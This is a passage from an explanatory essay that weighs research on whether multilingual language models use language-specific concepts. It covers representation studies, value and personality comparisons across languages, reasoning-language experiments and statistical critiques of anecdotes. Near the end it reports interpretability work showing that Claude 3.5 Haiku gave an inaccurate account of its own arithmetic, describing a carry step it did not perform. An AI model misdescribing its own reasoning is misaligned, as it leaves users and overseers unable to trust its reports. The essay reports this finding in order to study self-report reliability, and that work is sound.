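| Total training | Shared | 0.53 | 17% |
| Total training | Separate | 0.32 | 10% |

Δ*D* was above zero for every language in all four comparisons. But the eight comparisons in each row seem to share an English-only model, so one unusual run could raise all eight. The variation between seeds was also estimated from only three pairs of models. After 1,500 steps, its standard deviation was 0.18, about the same size as the effect.

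On the other hand, Δ*D* can be zero despite a real shift. Suppose chance moves a concept 2 units towards red in half of all training runs and 2 units towards white in the other half, so the average disagreement is 2. If Chinese text adds a real shift of 1 unit towards red, the disagreements become 3 and 1, which still average 2, so Δ*D* is zero. The table is therefore evidence that the added language changes something, but only weak evidence of how far a typical concept moved.

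The signed shifts, which show the end of a contrast that a concept moved towards, would be more informative. The paper gives twelve examples in which a concept moved towards one end with some added languages and towards the other end with others. But each bilingual condition had only one model, so chance could explain any single example. Training ten English-Chinese models and ten English-French ones would show whether "wedding dress" moves towards red on average in the first group but not in the second. The paper uses "wedding dress" to illustrate the idea, not as a measured result.

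A control with 100 everyday physical words, such as names of body parts, makes a cultural explanation less likely. In the comparisons with shared documents, the average Δ*D* was 0.483 for these words and 0.386 for the main concepts. Chinese and English speakers presumably have similar associations with the everyday words, so culture probably doesn't explain most of the measured change. The researchers accept this and describe the effect as a general change in representation.

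The difference was small at the input, largest in the middle layers and smaller again in the last ones. This pattern held when the researchers scaled all vectors to the same length. In the token embeddings (the starting vectors), the average Δ*D* was 0.014. The researchers take the gap between 0.014 and 0.386 as a warning that two models can look alike at the input but differ in deeper layers.

That gap is partly due to English-only models disagreeing less in their token embeddings to begin with, by 0.113 to 0.150. The increase of 0.014 is therefore about 11%, compared with about 14% for the vectors inside the model. A second measure, which counts how many of a concept's 25 nearest neighbours differ, changed slightly more in the token embeddings. The peak in the middle layers is a more reliable finding than the gap.

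### The language or the subjects people write about

Models trained on different languages also learn from different texts. If the Chinese texts describe more village weddings and the French texts contain more film dialogue, the models may differ because of the content rather than the languages. English translations of the same texts might then have produced the same differences.

Jumelet and colleagues used what suitable material they could find in each language and filled the gaps with subtitles, Wikipedia and other sources. The Dutch texts, for instance, include high-school exams. The researchers warn that such differences in source material could confound comparisons between languages. Matching the number of training steps does not remove these differences.

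Some effects depend on the language itself. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) tested models in Arabic and English on 58,086 names and other terms associated with Arab or Western culture. The performance gap between the two cultures was smaller in English. In Arabic, the models did worse on terms that are common in the training text but have several meanings, such as the name Jamila, which is also the ordinary word for "beautiful". They also did worse on terms that resemble words of other languages written in Arabic script, and tokenizers with larger Arabic vocabularies made the problem worse. Adding more text about Arab life would not necessarily fix these problems.

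Researchers could separate language from subject matter by training three groups of models on English plus one of the following:

1. texts written in Chinese;
2. English translations of those same texts;
3. Chinese translations of texts written in English.

If the first two groups move "wedding dress" towards red and the third does not, the cause is what the texts are about, and English text can give a model the Chinese association. If the first and third groups move it and the second does not, the cause is something about the Chinese language, such as which words share a character.

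### From small models to large ones

The models in *Double Trouble* learned from at most 100 million tokens, which is very little by current standards. Jumelet and colleagues trained even smaller models, with 17 million parameters, on single languages from the same collection. Where they had the most text, the models typically scored above 80% on subject-verb agreement. But they scored only 50% to 56% on a test of which properties belong to which concepts, where guessing would give 50%. A model that has learned little about wedding dresses is unlikely to have stable associations with them.

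The amount of training also affects how much models with different seeds differ. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of English models that differ only in their seed, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The models' predictions first grew more alike, while the models were learning how common each word is, then diverged as they started to use context. Later the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest did not. Predictions remained least alike for rare words and for content words, such as nouns and verbs.

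The models started to become more alike again at about the time they learned to use patterns from earlier in a text. Jumelet and colleagues cite evidence that learning to do this takes 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times as many as the models in *Double Trouble* were trained on. Their training may therefore have stopped when the differences between seeds were near their largest.

With more training, variation between seeds would probably shrink, making any effect of the added language easier to see. It is less clear whether that effect would shrink too. A large model has far more evidence of how English speakers write about weddings, which should make its English associations harder to shift. But Lindsey and colleagues found that a larger Claude model shares more features between languages than a smaller one, so text in one language has more opportunity to influence the other. The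 effect also depends on how much of the training is in the added language. That was half in the bilingual models, but Korean is likely to be a small part of what a commercial model learns from.

The researchers also measured only internal representations. They did not test whether an English-Chinese model writes about brides any differently from an English-only one.

### Why shared middle layers can still change

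Within one model, the representations of translations overlap most in the middle layers. *Double Trouble* found that differences between models were also largest there. These findings are compatible because the first comes from giving one model the same text in two languages, while *Double Trouble* gave the same English words to two models trained on different mixtures of text.

These invented numbers show how both can be true. They place "wedding dress" on a scale from −1 (white) to +1 (red):

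| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on English only | −0.8 | |
| Trained on English and Chinese | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The second row shows perfect sharing, since the bilingual model has the same representation in both languages. The English column shows a shift of 0.7 between the models. Training on any language that uses a shared representation can change it, and English prompts then activate the changed version. The changes are probably largest in the layers that both languages use, because training on Chinese and English text adjusts the same weights there.

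The models had little direct translation to learn from, because a check of the training data flagged fewer than one in a thousand non-English documents as containing substantial English. So the influence probably came mostly through the shared weights.

If large models work this way, a user does not have to write in Chinese to reach associations learned from Chinese text, because the model also uses them in English. Premise 3 would then be false for these associations. But the blended value of −0.1 describes neither a typical English wedding dress nor a traditional Chinese one.

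A capable model can avoid that by using context, such as whether the wedding is in Leeds or Chengdu. The language of the prompt is also context, and a model could use it to choose between associations it has in both languages.

### How word associations differ between languages

*Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis, Cahill and colleagues, 2023) measures how much associations differ in general, beyond the single example of the wedding dress. The researchers trained separate word embeddings on Wikipedia for each of 35 languages. They calculated the distances between words in each language and correlated these distances across languages. They also grouped the words into clusters, such as foods or body parts.

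Distances within a cluster matched better across languages than distances between clusters. For example, the relation between "earth" and "sun" is largely the same across languages, but the relation between astronomy and religion varies more. Correlations were modestly higher within clusters, by 0.038 on average. Concrete words also matched better than abstract ones.

Wikipedia covers different topics in different languages, so Lewis and colleagues repeated the analysis on 38,500 English essays from a language exam. The writers were native speakers of the same 35 languages and had answered the same 28 questions. The pattern was the same, with a gap of 0.058. Essays by people who shared a native language were also more alike than essays by people who didn't, even among high-scoring essays. Lewis and colleagues call this a "semantic accent".

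These essays count against premise 4, at least for associations, because the writers' associations were detectable in English text. But the essays cannot show whether the associations come from language or experience, since a student from Athens, for example, has both spoken Greek since childhood and lived in Athens. Lewis and colleagues suggest that both experience and accidents of vocabulary, such as one word having two unrelated meanings, play a part, but leave open how much each contributes.

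A study from October 2026 covers more languages but uses a less suitable tool. Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, took translations of 196 basic words, such as "hand", "water" and "two", in 81 languages. They used two older multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R-large. For each language, they ranked all 19,110 pairs of words by the distance between their vectors, and then compared the rankings:

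dissimilarity = 1 − rank correlation

A score of 0 means that two languages rank the pairs identically, and 1 means that their rankings are unrelated. The average was 0.910 in mBERT and 0.932 in XLM-R-large, or correlations of only 0.09 and 0.07. The scores do contain some signal, because the real translations matched better than all 2,000 random shufflings of the words. But if the scores described people, speakers of different languages would have almost nothing in common in how they relate hands, water and numbers, which is hard to believe.

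The method probably explains much of this. The researchers gave the models isolated words and used the last layer, where representations tend to be more language-specific. For one group of words in mBERT, the dissimilarity was 0.874 in the last layer and 0.828 in the middle. The two models' rankings of which language pairs differ most were also only moderately correlated (0.57). That correlation should be higher if the scores mainly reflected the languages.

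Wang and colleagues emphasise that "Socio-Cultural" words matched better across languages than words for nature and motion (dissimilarity of 0.874 versus 0.924 in mBERT). The label is misleading because this group contains colours, numbers, sizes and actions such as "cut", while words for family members are in the biological group. So words like "five" and "green" matched better than words like "tree" and "swim". This result also fits poorly with Lewis and colleagues' finding about concrete words, since most words for nature are concrete. The meanings that appear universal seem to depend on the choice of words and method.

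### Measuring speakers with one multilingual model

A multilingual model can make speakers of different languages look more alike than they are, because training mixes the associations of all its languages. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2023) gives some evidence of this for Arabic. It reports that models trained on one language appear to separate Arab names and terms from Western ones, while most multilingual models mix them.

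The same kind of model can also make speakers look more different than they are. It learns noisy vectors for languages with little training text and splits their words badly. Wang and colleagues excluded Javanese because more than half of its vectors in mBERT were identical. Milder problems of this kind in other languages would look like differences in meaning.

Training a separate model for each language avoids the mixing. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) compared an English, a Chinese and a French model on the same story, *The Little Prince*. They matched 1,649 sentences across the three versions, used half of them to find a rotation that maps one model's vectors onto another's, and tested it on the other half. The vectors correlated at 0.115 on average, beyond what they found with untrained models. The correlation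 rose from 0.054 in the first layer to 0.154 in the later middle layers, and English and French were generally the most alike.

None of these models had seen much text in the other two languages, so the shared structure must come mostly from similarities in what people write about and how. A correlation of 0.115 is low, but this does not show that the remaining differences come from language, since two English models with different seeds would not match perfectly either. A comparison like the one in *Double Trouble* would measure how much those two models differ.

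Zada and colleagues also compared the models with brain scans of 112 native speakers of English, Chinese or French who had listened to the story in their own language. A method trained to predict an English listener's brain activity from the English model also predicted the average activity of Chinese and French listeners, in nearly the same regions but slightly less accurately.

This is better evidence about speakers than vectors alone, and it suggests that listeners share much of what the story means to them. But it would not reveal a difference like the one between a white and a red wedding dress, because the researchers were looking for what the listeners had in common and used one children's book whose translators had tried to keep the meaning the same.

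## How answers change with the language of the question

People who think a model has separate Korean concepts often point out that it can answer the same question differently in Korean and in English. Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm that answers change with the language, but they can change in several ways. Suppose someone asks a model what to do about a sister who will not decide whether to sell their late parents' flat.

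| What differs | The Korean answer, compared with the English one | English instruction that might remove the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Gives the same advice more gently | "Be gentle" |
| Values | Cares more about family harmony than a quick sale | "Put family harmony first" |
| Knowledge | Mentions the deadline for Korean inheritance tax | "The flat is in Seoul" |
| Refusal | Declines to give legal advice | "Leave out legal advice" |
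| Concepts | Relies on an idea of the predicament that the model cannot use in English | None |

Only a difference in concepts would support the claim, because a model can differ in the other four ways while using the same concepts in both languages.

### Warmth and rigour in Claude's replies

*Claude's values across models and languages* (Anthropic, July 2026) analysed 309,815 conversations in which users asked for something subjective, such as advice about a new job. It drew equally on three Claude models and 20 languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language.

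The researchers began with 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in Claude's replies, and merged similar ones to get 339. Claude then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation. Replies marked as warm were often also marked as encouraging and less often as rigorous, so a single position between warmth and rigour can summarise many labels. A statistical method found four such axes:

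- deference or caution
- warmth or rigour
- depth or brevity
- candour (being open about uncertainty) or execution (giving a polished, confident result)

Together, the four axes capture only 15% of the variation in values between conversations.

Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it was polite, joked and praised users' ideas. It leaned most towards rigour in English and Russian, where it challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic points out that two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could get different impressions of how good it is.

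For scale, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 towards caution, a gap of 0.38. If positions on the axis follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time. A gap of that size between two languages would be hard to notice in a single conversation.

Hindi and Russian speakers ask Claude different things, so the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values users expressed. These controls may not remove every difference between the users. A user who jokes is more likely to get a joke back, and Anthropic lists tone, style, age and region among the other possible influences it has yet to study.

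The labels could also be biased. Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study, assigned them, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. It might, for example, count an ordinary Hindi courtesy as warmth. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but does not rule out remaining bias.

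Anthropic does not know what causes the differences. It suggests that training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with more data, or that some languages have more professional writing in their training text. Claude may also be following each language's conversational norms. None of these explanations requires a concept that Claude lacks in English.

The study could not have found such a concept anyway, because it used the same 339 values, all with English names, for all 20 languages. If Claude had expressed a value in Hindi that English has no word for, the study would have recorded the nearest value on the list or nothing.

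### Personality questionnaires

Unlike real conversations, a questionnaire gives every model the same items in every language. In a 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science*, researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China gave five chatbots a 60-statement personality test. They ran the test on each chatbot 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, and also ran it in French on the French chatbot Le Chat.

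Digital Trends reports that ChatGPT-4o scored 4.74 out of 5 for open-mindedness in English and 4.81 in Mandarin, while DeepSeek-V3 went from 4.83 to 4.81. The test measures each trait with 12 statements, so ChatGPT's rise of 0.07 adds up to 0.84 points, less than one step on the scale for one statement. Researchers may be able to detect such a shift reliably with 30 runs, but it is still tiny.

Gemini 2.0 Flash described itself as more conscientious and less prone to negative emotions in Mandarin. No chatbot's answers fully matched the survey results for people in the corresponding country. The researchers could not separate the effect of language from the effects of training data, model design or how the models interpreted the translated statements. If a Mandarin statement is slightly milder than the English original, a model may agree with it more for that reason alone.

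*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compared newer models in English and Chinese. The differences were smallest for GPT-5.4 and larger for Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2. Overall, the models scored lower on openness and emotional stability in Chinese. Earlier, ChatGPT-4o had been slightly more open-minded in Mandarin, and Gemini 2.0 Flash more stable. The questionnaires differed, so this comparison is rough, but if Chinese gave models access to one Chinese outlook, we would expect the shifts to agree more.

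Models from Chinese companies also more often failed to give a usable answer. Missing answers can change a model's average even if its opinions stay the same. Suppose a model gives eight items a 4 and two sensitive items a 2, for an average of 3.6. If it declines to rate the two sensitive items when asked in Chinese, its average in Chinese is 4.0.

It is also unclear what the scores mean. Zierahn and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, argue that human personality tests give a misleading picture of language models and that researchers should develop tests specifically for them. The chatbots in the Chinese study mostly described themselves as cooperative and dependable, which is how companies train assistants to behave.

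### More objects in English than in Chinese

Psychologists have reported that East Asians pay more attention to context than North Americans do. In one experiment, Japanese participants mentioned more background objects than Americans did when describing a scene. If a Chinese prompt made a model think as Chinese speakers are supposed to, its descriptions of a scene should include more background objects in Chinese than in English.

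Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, found the reverse. They had GPT-4o and the Chinese model ERNIE 4.5 describe a scene 100 times in each language. The models mentioned an average of 10.91 background objects in English and 10.07 in Chinese. Hu and colleagues suggest that English prompts lead to wordier replies, and longer descriptions usually mention more objects regardless of how the writer thinks. The difference between models was much larger than the difference between languages, with ERNIE averaging 12.31 objects and GPT-4o 8.66.

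A single reversed result might depend on the wording of the prompt, so the other tasks matter too. The table averages five of the measures over an American and a Chinese model. Image generators made the drawings.

| Measure | Expected in Chinese | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra objects drawn in a landscape | More | 8.91 | 10.71 |
| Background objects described in a scene | More | 10.91 | 10.07 |
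| Blaming a group for a problem at work | More | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| Pairing things by relationship, such as a seagull with the sky | More | 7.04 | 7.10 |
| Wanting to feel calm | More | 4.93 | 4.72 |

The average score in the pairing task differed little between English and Chinese because two large changes almost cancelled out. ERNIE's score fell from 6.78 in English to 5.30 in Chinese, the opposite of the expected change. The averages imply that GPT-4o's score rose from about 7.3 to 8.9.

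In this study, the direction in which language shifted a model's answers depended on the task and, for the pairing task, on the model. If a language activated its speakers' way of thinking, it should shift answers in the same direction on all the tasks that measure attention to context and relationships, and it should affect both models similarly. Assistant training also seems to affect some answers. When ERNIE rated in English how often it would ideally feel various calm emotions, it gave the maximum score in all 100 runs, which Hu and colleagues attribute to training that rewards a relentlessly positive assistant.

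The study's weaknesses affect the expected results as well as the reversed one. It used one wording per task in each language, and other AI models did the counting without a human check. The models that counted objects in the drawings received their instructions in the language of the original prompt, so some of the gap between 8.91 and 10.71 may come from the counting.

Other researchers have found more consistent effects in the expected direction. In a 2025 study, Lu, Song and Zhang asked language models how likely future changes were, such as two fighting kindergarteners becoming lovers as adults. PsyPost's *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly different* reports that answers in Chinese gave such changes a higher probability, which fits a view of the world as fluid. Zhang and Lu describe their effects as medium to large. So Chinese prompts sometimes produce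 answers typical of Chinese speakers, but this does not show that a model needs Chinese to produce them.

### Getting the same shift in English

Lu and colleagues also told the AI, in English, to take the perspective of an average person living in China. Its English answers then resembled those it usually gave in Chinese, according to Dataconomy's *LLMs show distinct cultural biases in English vs Chinese prompts* (2025).

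*A study has shown that ChatGPT displays different "personalities"*, from the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC), reports a similar result. Researchers there gave GPT-4o a personality questionnaire in six languages, and its answers varied with the language. They then kept the questionnaire in English and asked GPT-4o to answer as a native speaker from the UK, the US, Canada, Australia or Ireland. The answers changed with the country and matched national stereotypes.

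Changing the country therefore changed the answers, even though the language stayed the same. A prompt in Chinese may work similarly, by suggesting that the user is probably Chinese. This would fit the evidence that some neurons hold information about a country and affect answers in several languages.

The model may produce similar answers in different ways. When it answers in English as "an average person living in China", it may be imitating an English stereotype of Chinese people, whereas in Chinese it may be drawing on what Chinese people write. Researchers would have to compare the features active in the two cases to find out. But one English sentence was enough to produce the same pattern, which removes the main reason for inferring a Chinese-only concept from these answers.

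### The language a model reasons in

Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, often in English even when the question is in another language. Researchers can change the language of these steps while keeping the question the same. This tests what people mean by a model "working in Korean" more directly than comparing chatbot replies in two languages.

In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) tested open models, including Qwen3-32B, on 250 school maths problems and 198 expert-level science questions in several languages. They controlled which language the model reasoned in by giving it an instruction and writing the first few words of its reasoning in that language. They ran each test four times.

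Reasoning in English generally gave more accurate answers than reasoning in the language of the question. The advantage was larger for languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Telugu, and for the science questions. The English reasoning also more often included checking a result, dividing the problem into parts or abandoning a failed approach.

However, when reasoning in English, the model sometimes answered wrongly because it had mistranslated the question. Saji and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to identify these errors, which the model would probably have avoided by reasoning in the question's language. On the maths problems, they made up 77% of all errors in languages with little training text and 30% in those with a lot. On the science questions, they made up 33% to 44%.

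The models made these errors because they lost information when translating, especially from languages they knew less well. The maths and science questions were originally translated from English, so the errors are not evidence that the other languages can express something English cannot.

Another experiment translated the reasoning instead of the question. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) translated a model's reasoning from Swahili or Telugu into English, then had the model use the translation to answer. The model usually did better with the translation than with the original. Translation may have clarified some steps, but the likelier explanation is that the model is better at using English text. Accuracy can therefore depend on the language of the reasoning even when the ideas are the same.

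Models do not always perform best when they reason in English. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025), a model with 32 billion parameters did better on a broad exam when it reasoned in Chinese or French. The paper suggests that the length of the reasoning matters, since the exam questions needed only a quarter to half as many tokens as competition maths, where reasoning in other languages was more likely to fail. Concepts missing from English are unlikely to explain the result, because the exam was translated from English.

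Even the style of a model's reasoning can depend on details of its training. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* describes a model that was trained to reason in Japanese and penalised for writing more than 4,096 tokens. The researchers suspect that the penalty made its reasoning more concise. Someone who saw only the output might have attributed this to Japanese.

Saji and colleagues note that their results cover only maths and science, where a concept like *jeong* would hardly help. A better test would use scenes written in Korean about relationships, and questions about what the characters will do next. The model would answer them in three ways:

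1. reasoning in Korean;
2. reasoning in English;
3. reasoning in English after reading a detailed English description of *jeong*.

If the model did better reasoning in Korean than in English without the description, but no better than in English with it, the Korean words would probably have helped by prompting the model to use the idea, and English could have done the same. If the model did better in Korean even than in English with the description, the researchers would need to repeat the test with scenes that do not involve *jeong*. An equally large advantage there would suggest that the model is better at following Korean scenes in Korean.

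## Why individual reports are hard to verify

In a typical report, someone asks a chatbot the same question in two languages, gets a much better answer in one, and concludes that the language made the idea possible. *Same Question, Different Language, Different Answer?* (2026), a post by the Indonesian digital agency Graphie, describes asking ChatGPT about washing a car. The English reply seemed slightly off and the Indonesian one more logical, and the post tries to explain this by differences between the languages.

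The blog post *Japanese is the most powerful language in AI* (2025) claims that Google's Gemini thinks directly in Japanese and therefore understands untranslatable concepts such as *wabi-sabi* (the beauty of worn and imperfect things), *ma* (a meaningful pause or empty space) and *ikigai* (what makes life worth living).

Reports like these could be true, but outsiders can rarely check them. In January 2025, users noticed that OpenAI's o1 model sometimes wrote its reasoning in Chinese, and many people offered explanations. According to Gizmodo, Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI thinks nobody can back up such an observation about a deployed system because the models are too opaque.

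### What else could make the answers differ

Chatbots pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) had GPT-6 Luna label texts by emotion, then repeated the run with the same prompts. The labels matched 95.4% of the time. Written answers, such as advice about a family quarrel, can vary in many more ways than a label can.

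Translation is a form of rewording, and rewording a question within English can change a model's answer. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) notes that a slight rephrasing can lead a model to give a different number or reverse its preference between two options. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 opinion questions and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or by asking for the option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in 15 countries.

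Running each prompt many times does not rule out an effect of wording. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to pick the most important genes from a dataset. Each prompt produced very similar lists every time, but two prompts with nearly the same meaning produced different lists. Someone who gets one consistent answer in Korean and another in English may likewise have found an effect of wording.

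Models also handle some languages badly because they have seen little text in them. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put 48 Swiss ballot questions to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh, which has only tens of thousands of speakers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 47 of the 48 questions. A Mistral model did so on only half, and its share of yes answers rose from 17% in German to 82% in Romansh. But it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% is about 23 of 28 answers. Counting refusals as no would lower it to 48%. The model's poor Romansh seems a more likely cause of the shift than a way of thinking particular to the language.

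Uneven training data can also make models more accurate in the local language. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) tested models' estimates of what people in different societies find appropriate against survey results. Switching from English to local languages for 16 societies reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.11 scale points, depending on the model. People probably write more about their own norms in their own language, which may explain the improvement, but a norm that people can rate on a survey scale is not hard to state in English.

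Conversational norms also differ between languages, and Anthropic names this as one possible reason for the small average shifts it found when it studied Claude's values across 20 languages. A reader who is learning Korean might mistake an ordinary courtesy for an insight.

Many people switch languages mid-chat, so the second answer also depends on the earlier conversation. *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring* (Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova, 2026) tested this with 182 translated conversations. When the user went back to English after chatting in another language, GPT-5 replied in English more than 95% of the time, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 and Command R+ did so less than 8% of the time. If the earlier conversation can determine the language of the reply, it can easily affect the content too.

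Finally, people post striking cases and rarely write about getting the same car-washing advice twice. Some published anecdotes also contradict what Graphie's post would lead a reader to expect. In Asia Times, the anthropologist Gareth Barkin describes a friend who asked ChatGPT for advice in Indonesian. The reply was in Indonesian but put individual autonomy ahead of consensus and family harmony. Barkin went on to study several major systems and, according to the University of Puget Sound, where he teaches, concluded that they speak other languages while thinking with an "American mind".

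### Fifteen questions in six languages

In *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2025) set out to test such reports more systematically. Piper wrote 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. Some came straight from the survey and others were requests for advice. Human translators put them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Piper then asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each question three times in English and in each of the other five languages, for a total of 810 answers.

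Most answers hardly changed with the language. One question came from a woman who asked whether it was her fault that her husband had hit her during an argument. Every model told her in every language that it was not, and consistently pointed her to organisations that could help. The models also strongly disagreed in all six languages with the claim that a son's education matters more than a daughter's, although many people around the world would agree with it.

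The clearest exception was a question from someone who wanted to join a protest against new labour laws and whose sister thought it was dangerous. In English, DeepSeek helped the user reassure the sister. In Chinese, it did the same but also consistently discouraged the user from going and suggested petitions or writing to representatives. ChatGPT readily gave advice on protesting in Chinese, so the language alone does not cause the reluctance, which probably comes from how DeepSeek trained its model or what text it used.

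Piper cautions against being too quick to attribute differences between a model's answers in different languages to culture, because they are often random variation. When asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT listed good manners, independence and hard work in Chinese, and tolerance, independence and perseverance in English. Chinese texts might put more weight on manners and diligence, but DeepSeek, when asked in Chinese, consistently chose tolerance and respect for others as the most important qualities.

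Piper sent most of the questions through the companies' programming interfaces and tried a few in an ordinary chat window, where she noticed that Claude reasoned in English and then translated its answer. She suggests that if the other models did the same, that would explain why the answers were so uniform. This is a reasonable guess for Claude, but ChatGPT-4o does not write out hidden reasoning before it answers, so something else must explain its uniform answers. One possibility is that its middle layers use mostly the same concepts for different languages.

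### How often chance produces a clean split

Three runs per language are better than one, but still too few to rule out chance. Suppose a model is equally likely to give answer A or answer B on each run, whatever the language. The probability of three As in English is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, and the probability of three Bs in Chinese is also 1/8, so the probability of both is 1/64. The reverse, three Bs in English and three As in Chinese, is just as likely, so the probability that the model always gives one answer in English and the other in Chinese is 1/32.

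Six languages make 15 pairs, and 15 questions make 15 × 15 = 225 comparisons. With no real difference between the languages, the expected number of clean splits is

225 × 1/32 ≈ 7

for each model, or about 21 for three models. The splits come in clusters, because a language with three As can differ from several languages with three Bs. On average, about four of the 15 questions would show at least one, and the chance that none of them would is below 1%.

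The estimate of seven is the worst case. If the model gives answer A 90% of the time in every language, the probability of a clean split is 2 × 0.9³ × 0.1³ ≈ 0.0015, and 225 comparisons would produce about 0.3 clean splits on average. Many of Piper's questions had near-unanimous answers, so seven is too high for her test. But it is a reasonable estimate for questions that a model answers inconsistently, which are the ones likely to surprise someone.

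An ordinary report usually rests on a single answer in each language. If the model is equally likely to give either of two answers in both languages, its answers will differ between the languages half the time. If 1,000 people each asked such a question three times in each language, about 31 would by chance get one answer every time in one language and the other answer every time in the other, and could report it. With ten runs per language, the probability of such a split falls to about one in 500,000.

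More runs do reveal some differences that chance cannot explain. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, a blog post from March 2026, had four newer models rate how important and positive topics are for society on a scale from 0 to 100, with 20 samples per topic and language. Arabic prompts generally lowered the scores for homosexuality and abortion and raised those for religion, and the pattern was similar across models. Chinese prompts produced relatively high scores for homosexuality in GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which few people would have predicted from Chinese culture. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 times in Hindi.

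So language, or something that comes with it, can have a stable effect on a current model. But taking 20 samples does not remove the problem of wording, and the post warns that translation may have changed the meaning.

### A model's account of its own thinking

Some reports use the model's description of itself as evidence. The blog post about Japanese, for example, includes Gemini's explanation that it perceives meaning through "semantic vectors" and senses nuance mathematically. Gemini was presumably trained on many articles about how language models work, so it could repeat them without examining anything about itself.

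In one well-documented case, a model explained itself wrongly. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school.

Their attribution graph instead showed two groups of features working in parallel. One estimated the sum as "near 92". The other used the last digits, much like a memorised table in which a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95. The researchers found the same features when they traced the answer in the chat version of the question, and nothing in the graph corresponded to carrying a 1.

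Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do addition without such a guide. The same could easily happen with languages. People have written a great deal about how Japanese makes them think differently and how no English word captures *wabi-sabi*. A model that has read this can write that Japanese lets it think other thoughts, whether or not anything different happens inside it.

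Some self-reports may still be informative. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes one experiment in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. The overview concludes that any access models have to their own states is narrow, unreliable and dependent on the set-up. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that some of the positive results do not show that a model knows anything about itself that an outsider could not work out.

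*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out what a convincing self-report would need. The report must be accurate, the model must not simply have inferred it from its own earlier output, and the model must have registered the state internally before or while describing it. A user chatting with a model about *wabi-sabi* could not check whether its reports meet any of these conditions.

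A model's denial that it has a concept is also weak evidence that it lacks one. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models to behave in certain ways and asked them about that behaviour in a separate context. The models learned the behaviour long before they could report it faithfully. A model could therefore use a Korean concept well and still deny that it has it.

### Reading the answer through a translation

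Reports are even harder to verify for a reader who does not know the language. Techintrospect (2026), in *a powerful little AI trick everyone should know*, recommends telling a chatbot to think about a question in several languages, including ones the user does not speak, and then translate the results while preserving their nuance. A user who cannot read the original has no way to tell whether a new idea came from it or from the translation, and the same model writes both.

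*The Awakening of Artificial Intelligence* shows how much a translation can add to the original. It presents a four-line Sanskrit poem about a machine and consciousness, followed by several English versions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The simplest version describes knowledge arising in the depths of the mind but omits the Sanskrit word for "new". A version meant to convey more dimensions adds "algorithm", "database", "simulation" and "source code". None of these terms is in the word-by-word list on the same page, where the phrase translated as "source code" means only "language-seeds".

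The grammar changes as well. In the Sanskrit, "joined with human form" describes the machine, so the machine has become conscious. In most of the English versions, the human form, united with the machine, establishes consciousness. An English reader could find that idea profound and credit it to Sanskrit, when it came from a mistake.

Translation can also remove a difference between answers in two languages. If a Korean answer depends on *jeong* and the translator writes "affection", the English reader will see ordinary advice and conclude that using Korean made no difference. If the translation does keep the idea, then English can express it. This also applies to anything Techintrospect's readers gain from the Finnish.

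A report may still claim that the model would not have come up with the idea if the user had asked in English. *Bilingual Prompting*, a guide that recommends mixing Chinese and English in one prompt, says that mixing brings up ideas that neither language would alone, though it admits that the risk of false statements also rises. One of its sample prompts asks about electric cars in China's smaller cities and follows each Chinese term with an English explanation in brackets. The guide does not report the obvious comparison, which is to run the same prompt with the English explanations but without the Chinese.

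### A test that would count

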